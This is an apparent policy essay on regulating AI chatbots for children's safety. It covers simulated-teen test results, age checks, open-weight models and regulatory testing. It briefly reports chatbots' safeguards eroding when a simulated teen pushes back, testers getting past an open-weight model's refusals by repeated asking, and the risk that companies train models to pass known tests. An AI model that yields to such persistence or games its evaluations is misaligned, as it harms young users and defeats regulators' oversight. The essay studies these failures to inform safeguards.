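In about half of its 32,555 simulated conversations, *SAFE-Teen* used a teen-aware prompt, which told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and how to protect them. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% without the prompt to 24.9% with it, and every chatbot improved. Because the prompt combined the age with instructions, the result doesn't show how much the age alone would achieve.

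| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions worked best against behaviour a model can simply avoid, such as flirting. They did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which the model first has to recognise. A mandate could therefore curb sexual role-play without making models better at handling suicide risk, which worries parents most.

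Persistence also weakened the safeguards. Even with the instructions, the failure rate on requests for a mental health diagnosis rose by 9.9 percentage points when a simulated teenager pushed back after a chatbot declined. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports a similar problem with younger children. Telling models that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11 could improve their first answers, but some models' answers still got worse as the simulated child asked more questions. The largest declines were in smaller and older models, so this is weak evidence about the best current ones.

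These are simulations, and another AI model judged the *SAFE-Teen* conversations. When clinicians checked a sample, they usually agreed with the judging model about which criteria applied, but less so about whether a reply had met them. The exact percentages could be wrong, but such errors would not easily explain why some failures fell by more than half while others did not change.

Companies can avoid some of this unreliability by enforcing rules outside the model. Ordinary software can end a session after an hour, delete stored memories, or send a risky request to a weaker model. Such controls are predictable, but they suit rules about features better than rules that require judging, for example, whether a joke about not being around next week is a sign of suicidal intent.

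Some evidence suggests that better planning would help with those harder cases. *SAFE-Teen* examined the reasoning that some models write before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the situation called for, and 14% when it identified the risk and included a complete plan. Complete plans may have been more common in easier cases, which would account for part of the difference.

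### Getting the same thing elsewhere

British pornography sites that introduced age checks lost visitors, while some sites without checks grew. People have more ways around a restriction on AI, because they can download some models and run them on their own computers.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once somebody has a copy, the developer can't check who is using it, monitor what they do or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused tasks, but testers got past this by asking again a few times.

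Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. AISI found that they matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. It put the average gap in general capabilities since January at four months.

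A delay of several months can still be valuable, because security teams that get a powerful model first can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. But the head start only helps if they finish the repairs and users install them. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each.

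Ordinary criminals may not need the best model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked the recent increase in AI-driven attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". The agency said the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Access controls on closed models would do little against attacks like these, though they could delay more advanced ones.

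A teenager looking for a romantic chatbot doesn't need a frontier model, because an older one can be charming. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier performance within a year, so the delay that gives security teams time to prepare does little to protect children.

However, most teenagers will not install a model, and a safeguard for children can do a lot of good even if it doesn't stop determined children. In Ofcom's tracking study, only 4% of children reached a service with openly accessible pornography, even though an ordinary search could lead to one. Inconvenience is much more likely to deter a merely curious child than an attacker who expects to make money and can spend a week looking for another model.

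The ease of switching also affects how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. Suppose a false acceptance would do 9,999 times as much harm as a false rejection if the attacker had no alternative, but a refused attacker has a 90% chance of doing the same damage with an open-weight model. Refusal then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. The ratio falls to about 1,000 to 1, and the probability required for acceptance falls from 99.99% to 99.9%.

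Foreign services create a similar gap, because a company with no assets in the country can ignore a fine and users can use a VPN to reach a blocked website. Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that age rules could push children towards offshore chatbots and open models with the fewest protections. That has already happened on a small scale, as new services appeared for the teenagers Character.AI had barred.

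Regulation is harder when an app sends its users' messages to a model that another company runs, as many do. If a 14-year-old uses a homework app, the model's maker sees a request from the app's developer and may know nothing about the child. The maker could require developers to check ages or attach an age signal to each request, but it would have to trust them to do so honestly. The National Cyber Security Centre also mentioned illegal resellers of access to models, who can undo any check on the original customer.

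Winecoff and Cooper's rule is that the company controlling a product's features should be responsible. That rule is hard to apply here because two companies share control. The developer decides what the chatbot remembers and what instructions it receives, while the model's maker decides how the model was trained. A law would have to give each company duties over its own part, or each could blame the other when a safeguard fails.

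Governments have more influence over closed models than over open ones and have focused on the closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

### Whether a regulator can tell that it works

A regulator can test an AI model's behaviour more easily than it can test an age check. The Australian trial needed schoolchildren and their parents' consent, whereas a tester can run thousands of automated conversations with a chatbot overnight. If 300 randomly chosen test conversations produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in conversations of that kind is below 1%. Testing each of New York's twelve restricted features this way would take 3,600 conversations,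 about a ninth of the number in *SAFE-Teen*.

But the result applies only to the model the tester used. New York requires annual certificates for age checks, and a chatbot company could change its model the week after passing a similar test. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists cases where a company changed the underlying model while the product looked the same to users. They include an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o that researchers associated with more flattery, and a new Character.AI model that altered how its characters behaved.

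*Disrupted Companionship* notes that ChatGPT has sent sensitive conversations to different models, so a tester who asks routine questions could miss the model that answers a distressed teenager. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* points out that software between the tester and the model can change a message.

Regulators could respond by requiring companies to record which model gave each reply and to repeat the tests after every significant update. They could also run surprise tests through the public app. Automated tests are cheap, so repeating them on chatbots is more realistic than repeating a trial with schoolchildren. The testing works only if the regulator keeps some of the test conversations secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass them.

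Passing a test doesn't prove that a safeguard makes people safer. Many British sites installed age checks, for example, without any measurable change in how many children remembered seeing harmful content. Regulators may learn even less from surveys about AI harms, because chatbot conversations are private and the worst harms are rare.

One partial solution is to introduce a safeguard gradually. If a company gave a new protection to a randomly chosen half of teenage accounts for three months, it could compare reported distress or night-time use between the two groups. A regulator would have to rule this out for protections that would be wrong to withhold, such as crisis referrals. The method would also fail for rare attacks. If nobody attacked a power grid this year, that might be because trusted access programmes worked or because nobody tried.

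Even when something clearly goes wrong, a regulator may struggle to find out why. Several organisations may already share the work of an age check, and AI adds the model's maker and perhaps an app developer. Unless the law requires all of them to keep compatible records, a regulator may know that a 13-year-old received sexual messages but not whether the age check, the age signal or the model failed.

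### Alternatives to checking every user

A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. In the earlier example, 85% of users were adults, as were 99.1% of those who passed the check. If admitting a minor is less than about 5.7 times as harmful as refusing an adult (85 ÷ 15), the company can admit everyone without checking. If it is more than about 108 times as harmful, even someone who passes is too risky to admit. The check is useful only between those two ratios, and its cost and intrusiveness narrow the range further.

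| Approach | What adults have to do | Whom it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| The same safeguard for everyone | Nothing, but they can't use the restricted feature | People for whom the model breaks the rule |
| Safer default with an optional check | Prove their age to change the setting | Minors who pass the check |
| Flag that a parent sets on a device | Nothing | Children whose devices have no flag |
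| Duty to test and report | Nothing | People harmed by problems that the company finds but doesn't fix |

A universal safeguard is the best choice when few people lose anything by it, as with a rule against encouraging suicide. Some protections legislators designed for children would also help adults. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* quotes Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, as saying that adults are "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion". A universal rule works badly for security tools, because it would also deny exploit code to the people defending hospitals from cyberattacks.

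Trusted access programmes already combine a safer default with an optional check, and EPIC proposed the same for New York's social media feeds. This approach works less well for a chatbot's memory, because most adults probably want that feature and would have to either give up some privacy or accept a worse product.

ITIF opposes age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents could switch on the flag when they set up a child's device or later in its settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. Adult users would not have to do anything or hand over any data. California's system, by contrast, requires a birthdate or age for every account.

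The flag compares well with a voluntary age check. In the earlier example of 1,000 minors and 1,000 adults, 600 people in each group took a check that was 95% accurate. If unchecked users got the adult settings, the check protected 570 minors and restricted 30 adults. A flag on the devices of 600 minors would protect all 600, as long as they used only those devices, and would restrict no adults.

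ITIF goes too far in claiming that the flag would "solve" children's safety concerns. The flag depends on parents switching it on, and the children most at risk may have parents who are absent or uninterested. A teenager could also buy a cheap second phone. A flag is useful only for facts that someone else can vouch for in advance, as parents can for their child's age, so it would not work for identifying attackers.

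ITIF accepts some regulation of chatbots. It supports parental controls, common industry standards and referrals to crisis services when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts. It mainly objects to rules that treat every family alike or make every adult prove their age. This objection is strongest for mild harms on which parents reasonably disagree, such as a 16-year-old spending too long chatting, and weaker for harms that children conceal from their parents.

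Winecoff and Cooper accept age checks under certain conditions, calling them "a tool, not a solution". They argue that no system can offer the best accuracy, privacy, availability and resistance to cheating all at once, so lawmakers should state in the law what they are willing to give up. They want limits on how often checks mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Companies would have to act on the result of a check and report how the checks perform for different demographic groups. If an outside tester couldn't reproduce a company's figures, the regulator would investigate.

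Most of these conditions would also suit other user-level safeguards. Publishing tests is harder in cybersecurity, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help attackers. Winecoff and Cooper address a smaller version of this problem with age checks. They suggest that companies describe how they tested ways of cheating the checks in enough detail for others to repeat the general approach, without creating new security risks.

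A duty to test and report doesn't require any check on users. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, compares it to crash-testing a child's car seat before it goes on sale. Tech Policy Press considers this kind of regulation more adaptable to chatbots than rules about specific content, but vaguer and perhaps hard to enforce. A company could publish a long report and change nothing, so a law could also set a maximum failure rate for the most serious behaviours and require the company to withdraw any feature that exceeds it.

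### From child safety to frontier AI

Supporters and critics of child-safety laws disagree about whether such laws help with other risks from advanced AI. Transformer argued in November 2025 that they could, because some of the same measures, such as safety tests before release, would also help detect models that assist with biological weapons or escape human control. Weiss said that concern for children had brought safety into an AI policy debate that had focused on beating China.

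Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, told Transformer that federal law should ideally require transparency and audits for frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children as one part of that system. He welcomed the attention to child safety but worried about a patchwork of laws that each address one risk in a different way.

Anton Leicht, in *AI &amp; Child Safety*, argues against settling for narrow measures such as age limits and special modes for children. He makes several separate objections:

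- Children get round age limits or move to worse services.
- A children's version may get less attention from its developer, while its label reassures parents.
- Once a company has installed the required check, it can blame the child, the parents or the school for any harm.
- A quick fix for children would use up the political pressure for broader rules on how persuasive AI influences everybody.

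The evidence on the first objection is mixed. Soon after OpenAI first announced its age prediction system, Leicht wrote that age limits had failed on every platform "compelled to try them", but most of the British and Australian data did not exist yet. Those data show plenty of evasion, but also fewer visits to pornography sites with age checks and fewer Australian children with accounts.

His warning about blame is justified for laws that prescribe a method. In Texas, a site that follows the verification rules doesn't face the larger penalty when a minor gets through. Legislators can avoid this by holding companies responsible for what their products do as well as for checking ages. California's SB 1119, for example, lets children sue if they suffer actual harm.

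Leicht prefers regulatory markets, in which the government decides what safety should achieve and licenses private organisations to write the detailed rules and supervise companies. He thinks these organisations could adapt faster than legislators and would have a reason to look beyond shallow tests. But if AI companies could choose their private regulator, they might choose the most lenient, just as companies that pay for certificates may prefer an easy certifier. The government would have to watch the private regulators closely and withdraw licences from those that let harmful products through.

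Child-safety laws for chatbots could make other AI safeguards either harder or easier to pass. Legislators who have just passed a chatbot law may feel that they have dealt with AI. But SB 1119 also requires large operators to have independent safety audits, so in California concern for children has produced the kind of duty Brundage wants for frontier companies. Some of what the auditors learn would also apply to frontier audits, such as how to get access to a company's systems and how to track changes between versions of a model. The tests would have to be different, because an expert on adolescent mental health can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.
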